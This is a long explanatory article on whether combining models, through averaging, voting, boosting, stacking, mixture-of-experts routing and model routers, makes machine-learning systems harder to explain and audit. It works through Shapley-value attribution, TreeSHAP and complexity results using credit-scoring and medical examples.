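# Whether combining and routing between models makes AI systems harder to explain and oversee

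## How models are combined, and what explaining or overseeing them means

Many machine-learning systems use several trained models instead of one. A bank may average the scores of three credit models. A film service may feed the predictions of hundreds of rating models into another model, and a company that runs a chatbot may send easy questions to a small language model and hard ones to a large one. Models can also be combined inside a single model. Most leading language models with published designs contain many sub-networks and run only a few on each piece of text. Engineers combine models because the result is often more accurate than any of its parts, or because it costs less to run than one undivided model of the same size.

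Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) observe in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that researchers commonly treat systems that combine models as black boxes, even when they consider each model readable. But a system can be opaque in several senses, and a way of combining models may make one auditing task hard and leave another easy.

### One applicant, three credit models

Suppose a bank has three models, A, B and C. Each takes an application, x, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank lends when the final score is 0.5 or more. For one applicant, A returns 0.55, B returns 0.60 and C returns 0.20.

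An ensemble is a system that computes its output from the outputs of several trained models, which are its members (or base models). The plainest rule is averaging:

F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of member i and wᵢ is a fixed weight. With equal weights the applicant's score comes to 0.45, and the bank refuses the loan. Voting counts decisions instead of scores:

F(x) = the decision d for which the most members have fᵢ(x) = d

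A and B are above 0.5 and C is below it, so the bank now lends. The applicant and the models are the same in both cases, and only the combining rule differs.

Bagging and boosting are recipes for producing the members in the first place. In bagging, the bank draws n random samples D₁ to Dₙ from its records of past loans, fits one model to each, and then averages them or takes a vote:

F(x) = (1/n) Σₘ f(x; Dₘ)

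The random forest is a version of bagging whose members are decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions such as "is the debt above 20,000?". As Efron (2019) describes it in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, the algorithm draws a random sample of the cases and grows a tree on it, letting each split use only a random subset of the variables. It repeats this about a thousand times and takes the majority of the trees' predictions.

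Boosting builds the members one after another, and each new member corrects errors that the earlier ones left:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + λ hₘ(x)

The bank fits hₘ to the error that remains after m − 1 steps, and λ, a number such as 0.1, keeps each correction small. A boosted score for the same applicant might start at 0.70, then fall by 0.20 at the second step and 0.05 at the third, which again gives 0.45. Each member of a bagged ensemble is a complete credit model that a loan officer could use by itself, but the third member of the boosted ensemble contributes only a correction of −0.05, which can't be interpreted as a judgement of an applicant.

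### Breiman's grades and the Netflix Prize

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The prediction grades are based on measured errors. On a letter-recognition data set, the error fell from 12.4% with one tree to 3.4% with a forest. It fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer set, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes set.

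Breiman used an anecdote to illustrate how readable a single decision tree can be. He grew a large tree from data on delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained it to a room of the state's judges. One split singled out District N for its long delays, and on his way out Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known it all along. But Breiman called it "a Herculean task" to work out how 100 trees arrived at a vote.

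The same paper also gives a reason to discount the A+. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error. A slightly different set of court records might therefore have given the judges a different but equally clear explanation.

Stacking adds a layer. The bank trains a further model, the meta-model g, to turn the members' outputs into the final output:

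F(x) = g(f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₙ(x))

If g is a linear regression, its weights come from the data and some may be negative. With weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, our applicant scores 0.68 and gets the loan. If C had returned a better score, 0.60 instead of 0.20, the applicant's final score would have dropped to 0.56.

Stacking won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. Entrants had to predict customers' star ratings of films with an error 10% lower than that of Netflix's own system. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes one of the winning team's meta-models, a set of boosted trees that took in 454 predictors, along with facts such as the date of the rating and the number of films the user had rated. These facts let the trees combine the predictors differently for different users. The trees' output was one of many inputs to a final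 linear blend. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) reports that this blend used roughly 800 sets of predictions, and that its weights did not have to be positive or add up to 1.

Many of these predictors added very little accuracy. Koren's trees reached an error of 0.8603 stars with all 454 predictors and 0.8606 with a selection of 75. Töscher and colleagues could pass the 10% mark with only 18 results, but 11 of those were themselves blends, so the 18 results relied on more than 18 models.

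### Gates and routers

In an average, the weights stay the same for every applicant. A gate is a small network that computes new weights for each one:

F(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

The weights gᵢ(x) are positive and sum to 1. If the gate returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for our applicant, the score is 0.525 and the bank lends. For an applicant with a different record, the gate might put nearly all the weight on C. This soft gating, in which every member still runs, is the original form of the mixture of experts (MoE). The experts are the sub-networks whose outputs the gate weights.

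The design goes back to 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained small mixtures to distinguish four vowels using two frequencies from recordings of 75 speakers. They saw that if the blended output is trained directly, each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, much as in boosting, and many experts end up sharing every case. So they compared each expert's output separately with the right answer, which made the experts compete. In every run with four or eight experts, the gate gave practically zero weight to all but two or three. A graph showed how the remaining experts divided the work, with one separating the first pair of similar vowels and the others separating the second pair.

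Today's language models use a sparse version, and following it takes some vocabulary. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each a step of computation. At every layer a vector of numbers, the hidden state, represents the token in its context. An ordinary layer contains one feed-forward network, a block that transforms this vector. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard form of the MoE layer, which replaces that block with many parallel experts. A router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores, the set T(x):

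y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T(x)

Here x is the hidden state and Eᵢ(x) is the vector that expert i returns. The experts outside T(x) are not run on that token, which saves computation. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 42 billion are active at a time. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* credits DeepSeek V3 with starting the recent wave of large open models of this type. DeepSeek V3 is a Chinese model from December 2024, with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found that the ten models ranked highest by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, among those whose designs are public, were all mixtures of experts.

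If the bank gave the loan file to such a model, each expert inside it would only transform a vector, and none would be a credit model like A, B or C. One of the models that Ye and colleagues studied has 48 MoE layers, so it would make 48,000 separate selections to process a 1,000-token file before it began its answer.

A model router works at the other end of the scale and picks one whole model for each request:

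F(x) = fₖ(x), where k = r(x)

The bank might, for instance, send applicants who earn more than 40,000 to C and everybody else to A.

### Why nobody can simply read a hidden state

Superposition makes it hard to learn what an expert does by looking at the hidden states that reach it. Superposition means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, the single units whose values make up its vectors. As a result, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In the bank's language model, one neuron might respond both to missed payments and to text in French, so an auditor could not tell from a high value which of the two was present.

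A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to undo this. It rewrites the hidden state x as a much longer list of features, sets all but the few strongest to zero, and rebuilds the original vector from what remains. Training minimises the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Ideally each feature is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one concept, but this formula measures only how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. Features are labelled after training. Lasy and colleagues, for example, generated a description of each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, so a label is a hypothesis about the feature and can be wrong.

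### Source, reasons and tests of the parts

An auditor who calls the bank's system opaque may mean that they can't tell which component produced an output, which inputs led the component to produce it, or whether tests of the components reveal anything about the whole system. Even a system of two or three models can be opaque in one of these senses but not in another.

How easily an auditor can identify the source of an output depends on how the models are combined. With the model router, the auditor can see from the log that C decided the case because the applicant earns 41,000, and that the bank refused. With the plain average, all three models together produced the score of 0.45. The auditor can still try ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component and measuring how the output changes. If the auditor drops C and averages the other two scores, the result rises to 0.575 and the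 bank lends, which makes C look decisive. If the auditor instead sets C's score to zero and still divides by three, the result falls to 0.38 and the bank still refuses. Both procedures are called ablation, so a result means little without knowing what, if anything, replaced the missing component.

To find the reasons, auditors mostly rely on post-hoc explanations, which they compute from a finished system after it has made its decision. Some are attributions, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, often using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. Bassan and colleagues also study sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs that fix the decision whatever the other inputs are, and contrastive explanations, which are sets of inputs whose change could reverse it. If C is a single decision tree, the auditor can just follow the applicant's path through it and may find that two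 missed payments led to the refusal.

That account is true of C but misleading about the bank's decision. If the same applicant had earned 39,000, the router would have chosen A, which scores this record at about 0.55, and the bank would have lent the money. An explanation of C alone cannot show this, because the income limit is in the router.

The same limit undermines a part-by-part audit, in which an auditor tests the components separately and draws conclusions about the combined system. Suppose the auditor checks that a higher income never lowers the score. A and C both pass, but the routed system fails at 40,000. If no weight is negative, an average of models that pass this test also passes, because no model's contribution falls as income rises. Separate tests are therefore enough for an average but not for a routed system, although the source of a score is easier to find with routing.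 The stacked system, which gives C a weight of −0.3, has neither advantage.

The accuracy of individual models does not reliably predict the accuracy of their combination either. Töscher and colleagues found that the best models for a large blend were not the ones that predicted best alone. When they trained models past the point of lowest individual error, the models' own errors rose but the blend's error fell. An auditor who tested each model separately would have judged the extra training to be a mistake.

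## Averaging and voting: dividing a prediction among members and inputs

An average is the easiest combination of models to split into each model's contribution. Suppose the bank's three models, A, B and C, return 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 for a new applicant. The average is 0.6, and since each score counts for a third, A contributes 0.30, B 0.13 and C 0.17. Anyone who has the three scores can check how much each model contributed to the 0.6.

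The result of a vote is harder to divide among models than an average. Suppose all three models vote to lend, and two votes are enough. An auditor who uses leave-one-out credit ablates each model in turn by dropping its vote. Two yes votes always remain, so the bank still lends, and each model gets zero credit even though all three supported the loan.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids this by averaging credit over every order in which the models could join the vote. In each order, the model that settles the outcome when it joins gets all the credit. Here that is always the second model to join. Each model is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

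Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, interpret a model's Shapley value as the chance that it casts the pivotal vote when models join in random order. They apply it to ensembles that average probabilities and compare the average with a threshold, and they count a missing model's contribution as zero. Under this rule, the applicant with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 reaches the bank's threshold of 0.5 only when all three models have joined, because even the two highest scores, from A and C, contribute only 0.47 together. The last model to join is therefore always pivotal, and each model again gets a third of the credit. B gets as much credit for the loan as A, although B's own score was below the threshold. Leave-one-out now gives every model full credit, because removing any of them reverses the decision. Its credits add up to three here and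 added up to zero for the unanimous vote, while Shapley credits add up to one in both cases.

So A supplied half of the score but only a third of the decision, and an auditor has to specify which of the two they are dividing. Rozemberczki and Sarkar measured a third quantity, credit for being right, which the bank could calculate only once it knew whether the applicant had repaid. They found that the more complex models in an ensemble were often responsible for both its correct and its incorrect decisions. Calculating exact credit takes much more computation as models are added, since ten models can join in 3.6 million orders, but the number of steps in their approximation grows only with the square of the number of models.

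In a random forest, dividing credit among the trees has little value. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts in the file affected the decision, and hearing that tree 412 supplied a thousandth of it doesn't help.

### From members to inputs

The Shapley value can also divide a prediction among input features. The features now join one at a time, and each gets its average effect on the model's output:

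φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S of features that leave out i

M is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i also becomes known. The values φᵢ add up to the difference between the actual output and v(∅), the output when no feature is known.

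The formula is linear in v, and that makes averages easy to explain. Let F be the average of n models, and suppose the auditor fills in unknown features in the same way for all of them. Then what F would return when it knows only S is the average of what its members would return:

v_F(S) = (1/n) Σₘ vₘ(S)

If we put this into the Shapley formula, the second bracket becomes an average of n brackets. The first bracket doesn't depend on the model, so the whole expression splits:

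φᵢ(F) = (1/n) Σₘ φᵢ(fₘ)

When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, its attribution is the average of the members' attributions. This also holds for sums with any fixed weights, including negative ones, and for the sum of corrections in a boosted model. It fails for a majority vote, because a vote is not a weighted sum of the members' outputs. Computing exact explanations for some voting ensembles is provably intractable.

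### When reasons cancel

Suppose models A and B both start from a typical score of 0.5 and give an applicant 0.6. In A, income adds 0.3 and the length of the credit history subtracts 0.2. In B, income subtracts 0.3 and the length of the credit history adds 0.4. The averaged attribution is zero for income and +0.1 for the length of the credit history.

This correctly describes the average, since income had no net effect on the score. But an auditor who saw only the averaged figures would not learn that the two models disagree about whether this income is good or bad, or that income would affect the score if the bank retired one of them. The models' similar scores would not reveal this either.

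Cancellation can also be useful. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) points out that a forest's trees often split on features that carry no information, and that the effects of these splits should tend to cancel over many trees. Opposite attributions may therefore be just noise in a forest of a thousand randomised trees, but they are more likely to reflect a real difference between a bank's three separately built models. Because of linearity, an auditor can check for opposite attributions with little extra computation, since the members' attributions either have to be computed to get the average or can easily be recovered. Reporting the average size of the income effect, 0.3, next to the net effect of zero would expose the conflict.

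### TreeSHAP

This arithmetic has had the most practical use in tree ensembles. Before 2017, popular software packages measured a feature's importance mainly by its gain, the total reduction in error from all the splits on that feature. A method by Ando Saabas explained single predictions by following the case down the tree and crediting each split with the change in the average outcome. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that both methods are inconsistent, meaning that a model can come to rely more on a feature while the feature's measured importance falls.

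Their example has two trees that predict a disease score from fever and cough, with the same number of patients at each leaf. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, and returns 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second tree splits on cough first, and returns the same scores plus 10 for anyone with a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, fever and cough receive credit as follows.

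| Method | Fever, first tree | Cough, first tree | Fever, second tree | Cough, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in the second tree, but its Saabas credit falls from 40 to 25, only because the split on cough has moved to the top. Its Shapley credit rises from 30 to 35.

TreeSHAP computes these Shapley values quickly. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) begins with a slow version, which finds v(S) by working down from the top of a tree. If a split uses a feature in S, the algorithm follows the patient's branch. If the split uses an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. It then adds up the weighted leaf values. In the first tree, the fever branch leads to a node where half the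 training cases had a cough, so v(fever) is 40. By the same rule, v(cough) is 40, v(∅) is 20 and v(both) is 80. Fever therefore adds 20 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, which averages to 30.

The slow version repeats this for every subset of features. With T trees, at most L leaves per tree and M features, it takes O(TL·2^M) time, which doubles with each extra feature.

The fast version goes through each tree only once. On the way down, it keeps a short table of the proportion of all subsets that would reach the current node, with a separate entry for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. When the path reaches a new feature, the algorithm extends the table. If the feature has already appeared on the path, the algorithm first undoes the earlier extension. At a leaf, it removes each feature on the path from the table in turn, calculates how much more weight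 the leaf gets when that feature is known, multiplies this by the leaf's value and adds the result to the feature's total. A path contains at most D features, where D is the depth of the tree, and removing one takes at most about D steps, so the running time is O(TLD²).

With 100 trees of depth 6, each with 64 leaves, and 20 features, that means 230,400 steps instead of about 6.7 billion. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 input features, in 0.08 seconds. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) made the method between 1.06 and 10.6 times faster on ordinary processors by using calculations at eight fixed points instead of the table, and its code has replaced the older version in the XGBoost library.

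The algorithm explains each tree separately and adds up the results, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of trees. Combining trees makes this kind of explanation slower to compute but no more difficult. The totals show only how much each input moved the sum of the trees' outputs. They don't show how the trees reached those outputs, which was the task that Breiman called Herculean.

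### Many Shapley values for one prediction

Supporters of Shapley values often argue that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that this is true only once v is fixed, and a model doesn't come with a v. Someone has to decide what the model "would return" without the applicant's income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that this decision is often the most consequential one in the procedure.

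One option, called the interventional (or marginal) version, is to fill in the missing income from a background set of other applicants, regardless of what else is in the file. The results depend on the background. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 for every thousand of income, and our applicant earns 40,000. If the background is all applicants, who average 35,000, income contributes +0.05. If it is approved customers, who average 50,000, income contributes −0.10, so it now counts against the same applicant in the same model.

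The conditional (or observational) version instead uses only people who match the applicant on the known features. This avoids impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, but it can give credit to features the model never uses. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, a model returns y² and ignores x. In almost all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both are 5. The model's output for that case is 25, against an average of 2.5. Knowing either value is enough to identify the case, so x and y split the difference equally and x gets 11.25. An auditor might therefore conclude that a bank was using a protected characteristic it had removed.

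The rule for averages depends on linearity, which conditional values satisfy as long as the auditor uses one list of features and one background for every member. Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional values violate linearity, but their example uses a different list of features for each function. They add a second function, equal to x, to the first, and credit y with 22.5 from the first function, nothing from the second and 13.25 from the sum. The first two figures treat y as the only feature of the first function and x as the only feature of the second. If both functions are explained over both features, y gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The same mismatch may explain the large violations they found in a two-tree ensemble.

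The usual form of TreeSHAP fills in missing features from the training counts stored in the tree, so its results depend on how the tree is laid out. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues built two trees that return the same output for every input but split on the two features in a different order. For 27% of cases, the features swap places in the ranking. In those cases, the two features' attributions work out to −0.49 and −0.25 in one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. The interventional values are −0.40 and −0.35 in both trees. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains a similar pair of trees in which a feature's attribution is positive in one and negative in the other.

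This matters to lenders because US law requires them to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. It is less clear how often it changes the answer in practice, since both examples are single trees with numbers chosen to make the point. In Campbell and colleagues' experiments with whole ensembles, the usual, layout-dependent form of TreeSHAP differed little from the interventional form compared with how much it differed from their own method. Still, Wettenstein and colleagues say the layout-dependent form is the most widely used because it is fast.

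That reason has become weaker. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) gives a way to average exactly over a large background set. The method sorts the background cases once by the pattern of splits they satisfy, and after that the computation needed to explain an applicant's prediction doesn't depend on the number of cases. But the computation needed for the preparation grows exponentially with tree depth, so the method suits shallow trees.

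### Choosing a version

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that having several versions is not a defect, because they suit different purposes. A rejected applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model, which requires interventional values. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the world rather than one particular model, so conditional values, which share credit among correlated genes, are better.

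They tested both claims. On data from the lending site LendingClub, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by interventional or conditional value, and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But in a logistic regression, the interventional value is the change in the log odds from setting a feature to its average, so this result was almost guaranteed. The gene experiment is more informative. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. A different regression method, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, made the interventional values reflect the correlations too, so the choice of model can provide some of the same benefit.

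For a bank, the advice is sound but incomplete, because it favours interventional values without specifying which background to use. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a single explicit baseline, which makes the choice visible, although someone still has to make it. The baseline could have the same age as the applicant, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

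Campbell and colleagues tried to do without a background. Their method, Eject, follows the applicant down the tree, stops at the first split on an unknown feature, and returns the average outcome at that node. They call the resulting values "model-true", meaning that features not on the applicant's path always get exactly zero. TreeSHAP can give such features substantial credit because it also explores branches the applicant never took. The differences can be large for individuals. For one breast cancer patient, TreeSHAP ranked one gene as the main driver of the prediction, while Eject gave that gene very little credit, and two other genes had opposite signs under the two methods.

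However, Eject also depends on the tree's layout, as Filom and colleagues show. In the fever and cough example, the first tree returns 80 only if both symptoms are present, so the symptoms play identical roles. Eject gives fever 40 and cough 20 because the tree splits on fever first. A tree that split on cough first would make the same predictions but reverse the credit. Eject describes the route through one particular tree exactly, but it adds another version to the list of Shapley values without settling which is right.

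Attributions can also shift when the training data change slightly. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) calculates how much they could shift if a few extra cases with unknown outcomes landed in a tree's leaves. If 20 of the 60 cases in a leaf are positive, one extra case would put the leaf's value between 20/61 and 21/61. The method finds the placement of the extra cases that moves each attribution the most, and reports an interval instead of a single number.

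For one patient whom a tree classed as not diabetic, glucose had an attribution of 0.137 and body mass index 0.130, both against diabetes. With two extra cases, the intervals were 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135. These overlap, so a doctor shouldn't name either feature as the single main reason, but both are clearly above the interval for age, 0.053 to 0.073. Zhu and colleagues also retrained their models on 100 resampled data sets. In forests, features with wider intervals tended to have attributions that varied more after retraining, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.92, compared with only 0.36 to 0.57 in single trees. The forest intervals are approximate and may be wider than necessary.

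All these intervals assume a fixed background and fixed splits. The bank could therefore report a narrow interval around +0.05 for our applicant's income, and another narrow interval around −0.10 after changing the comparison group.

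## When an exact explanation of an ensemble is too hard to compute

TreeSHAP is fast even for large ensembles of trees, but Bassan and colleagues proved that several kinds of exact explanation, including Shapley values, are intractable for tree ensembles. The two results are compatible because TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' outputs, while the proof concerns the class the ensemble picks by vote.

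The proof relies on a definition called computational interpretability, a term that Bassan and colleagues take from Barceló and colleagues (2020). Under this definition, a type of model is interpretable if a computer can generate explanations of its decisions in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. The definition does not require that a person be able to understand the explanations.

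### Five questions about one patient

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, describe a forest small enough to check by hand. Three trees vote on whether a patient has heart disease. Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain. Tree 2 votes yes if circulation is poor and the patient weighs more than 75. Tree 3 votes yes if circulation is good and the patient has blocked arteries, or if circulation is poor and the patient has chest pain. A patient with blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70 gets yes votes from Trees 1 and 3, so the forest predicts heart disease.

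Bassan and colleagues study five questions about decisions like this one:

1. Is a given set of features a sufficient reason? Blocked arteries and chest pain are, because the answer stays yes whatever the patient's circulation and weight.
2. How small can a sufficient reason be? Here it takes two features.
3. What is the smallest set of features whose change could reverse the answer? One feature is enough, either blocked arteries or chest pain.
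4. If we know only some of the features, what share of the possible patients get the same answer? Among patients with blocked arteries, it is half.
5. What is the Shapley value of each feature? If every feature is equally likely to go either way, chest pain gets 0.40, blocked arteries 0.32, circulation 0.03 and weight −0.06.

A computer can answer all five questions by checking each of the 16 possible patients. With 60 yes-or-no features there would be about 10¹⁸ patients to check, so a computer would need a shortcut, if one exists.

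A problem is in the complexity class NP if a yes answer can be checked quickly. For example, anyone given an altered patient record can run the forest on it and confirm that the decision has flipped. In coNP, a no answer can be checked quickly, as when one counterexample shows that a set of features isn't sufficient. Σ₂ᵖ problems involve one search inside another, as when each candidate set of features needs its own search for counterexamples. #P problems involve counting all the solutions. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. No problem that is hard for any of these classes has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has ruled out.

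The table gives the results for trees and linear models. A linear model adds up points for each feature and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold.

| Question | One tree | Vote of trees | One linear model | Vote of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
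| Smallest change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Share with the same answer | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Every question is harder to answer for a vote of decision trees than for a single tree. The last two questions are already hard for a single linear model, but only if its weights have many digits. A single linear model with small whole-number weights is easy to explain, but a vote of many such models is still hard to explain.

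### A logic puzzle inside a vote

The main proof turns a problem about rules into an ensemble. Suppose a bank has n rules and lends to anyone who satisfies at least one of them. We can build a tiny model for each rule, which votes yes if the applicant satisfies it, and add n − 1 models that always vote yes. A majority of the 2n − 1 votes is n, so one satisfied rule is enough for approval. The ensemble therefore approves everybody exactly when the rules cover every possible applicant, and checking whether they do is coNP-complete even if each rule mentions only three features.

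Every member of this ensemble is very small, so Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the aggregation and that making the members smaller doesn't remove it. They prove this for all five questions. They needed a new argument for the smallest sufficient reason because they found a gap in an earlier proof for forests, in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021). However, almost half the members of the ensemble in the proof ignore the applicant, and no bank would train an ensemble like that. The proof therefore shows that some ensembles are very hard to explain, but not that typical ones are.

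An ensemble of neural networks, by contrast, can't be in a harder class than a single network. If we place several networks side by side and add a final layer that counts their votes, we get one larger network with the same output. But all five questions are already hard for a single network, so this doesn't help an auditor much.

### Two scorecards and a hundred trees

For linear models, exact explanations become hard to compute once an ensemble has two models. Suppose a loan application has four yes-or-no items, worth 3, 5, 7 and 11 points. One model approves if the total is at least 15, the other approves if it is at most 15, and the bank lends only if both approve. Each model is easy to satisfy alone, since ticking every item satisfies the first and ticking none satisfies the second. Satisfying both requires finding items that add up to exactly 15, which here are 3, 5 and 7.

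This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use a reversed version, in which one yes vote is enough for approval and the two models both reject only when a subset's sum equals the target. The ensemble then approves everyone exactly when no subset sums to the target. The result also covers mixed ensembles, so adding two linear models to a set of trees can make an exact explanation intractable to compute.

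The difficulty depends on how many digits the numbers have. With small whole-number points, we can keep a list of the totals we can reach. After the first item the list is 0 and 3, after the second it is 0, 3, 5 and 8, and the third adds 7, 10, 12 and 15. We can ignore totals above 15, so the list never needs more than 16 entries. Two ordinary credit scorecards with small whole-number points are therefore easy to check using a list of pairs of totals. The subset-sum proof relies on weights with so many digits that the list becomes too long to be practical. An auditor could round a trained model's weights to shorten the list, but would then be explaining a slightly different model.

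Exact explanations are easier to compute for ensembles of only a few decision trees. Each leaf has a list of conditions, such as an income above 30,000 and no missed payments. An auditor can pick one leaf from each tree, check whether their conditions are compatible, and count the votes. Three trees with 8 leaves each give 8³ = 512 combinations, which cover every possible applicant. A hundred such trees give 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations contain contradictory conditions, but no known method can skip enough of them to make the computation feasible in every case.

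For a fixed number of trees, four of the five questions can be answered in polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for one tree. A sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is still quick to find, though it may not be the smallest.

Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, which a computer can handle. But using so few trees may reduce accuracy. Izza and Marques-Silva tried between 30 and 200 trees and found that 100 worked best. Bassan and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that limiting the leaves per tree allows efficient explanation of arbitrarily large ensembles. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of trees, so the hundred trees above have 8^100 combinations even with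 only 8 leaves each.

### Why TreeSHAP is fast anyway

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) helps to explain why exact explanations are easy to compute for sums but not for votes. When features are independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Suppose three trees each vote yes for half of all applicants. The average number of yes votes is 1.5, which we can work out one tree at a time. But the share of applicants who win a majority could be anything from 25% to 75%, depending on how the trees' yes votes overlap. To find that share, we have to consider the trees together, which again means working through combinations of leaves.

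Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that, for a tree ensemble, both interventional Shapley values and those measured against a single baseline can be computed in polynomial time when they explain the summed score, but are hard to compute when they explain the predicted class. Conditional Shapley values can be NP-hard to compute even for the score of a single tree.

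Bassan and colleagues show that a "soft-voting" ensemble, which adds up scores, is as hard to explain as a weighted vote if its output is a yes or no. If a bank uses a boosted model to accept or reject applicants, the model's score is therefore easy to explain, but its decision is hard to explain. Marzouk and colleagues' summary, that soft-voting ensembles are easier to explain than "hard-voting" ones, which count votes, could mislead an auditor who needs to explain such decisions.

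An explanation of a model's score can differ greatly from an explanation of the decision based on it. Suppose a short credit history lowers an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.7, and the bank lends to applicants who score above 0.5. An attribution for the score assigns −0.2 to the credit history, even though the bank would have lent either way. A rejected applicant usually wants to know about the decision, but TreeSHAP is fast because it explains the score, which is easier.

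Even exact scores may not give a useful explanation. *The Explanation Game* (2025) gives an example with two inputs between −0.5 and 1.5. If the first input is at least 0.5, the model returns it and ignores the second. Otherwise, the model ignores the first and returns the second plus 1 if the second is at least 0.5, or the second minus 2 if it isn't. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the second input has no influence on it. But if both inputs are spread evenly over their range, the Shapley values for this case are 0 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. Knowing the first input raises the expected output by 0.5 when the second is unknown and lowers it by 0.5 when the second is already known, and the Shapley value averages these two effects to 0.

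### What solvers achieve on real forests

Izza and Marques-Silva showed that sufficient reasons are often quick to find, even though the worst case is hard. They used a SAT solver, a program that finds a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that there is none. Their method translates the forest into such conditions and adds the condition that the vote must change. It starts with all the patient's features fixed and releases them one at a time. In the heart disease example, the solver can't change the vote when weight and circulation are released, so neither is part of the reason. Releasing chest pain or blocked arteries lets the vote change, so both stay fixed.

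They tested this on 32 data sets, with forests of 100 trees between 3 and 8 levels deep. On a laptop, the average time per explanation was under a second for all but three data sets. Explanations for one of the slowest, which had 64 features and ten classes, took 2.78 seconds on average and 14.64 at most. The method was also faster than Anchor, a popular heuristic with no guarantee of correctness, in 8,438 of 8,746 cases. These forests were fairly shallow, so we can't infer from these results how long the method would take on a thousand deep trees. For boosted trees, which add up scores, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points to MaxSAT, a related type of solver that can also maximise a total.

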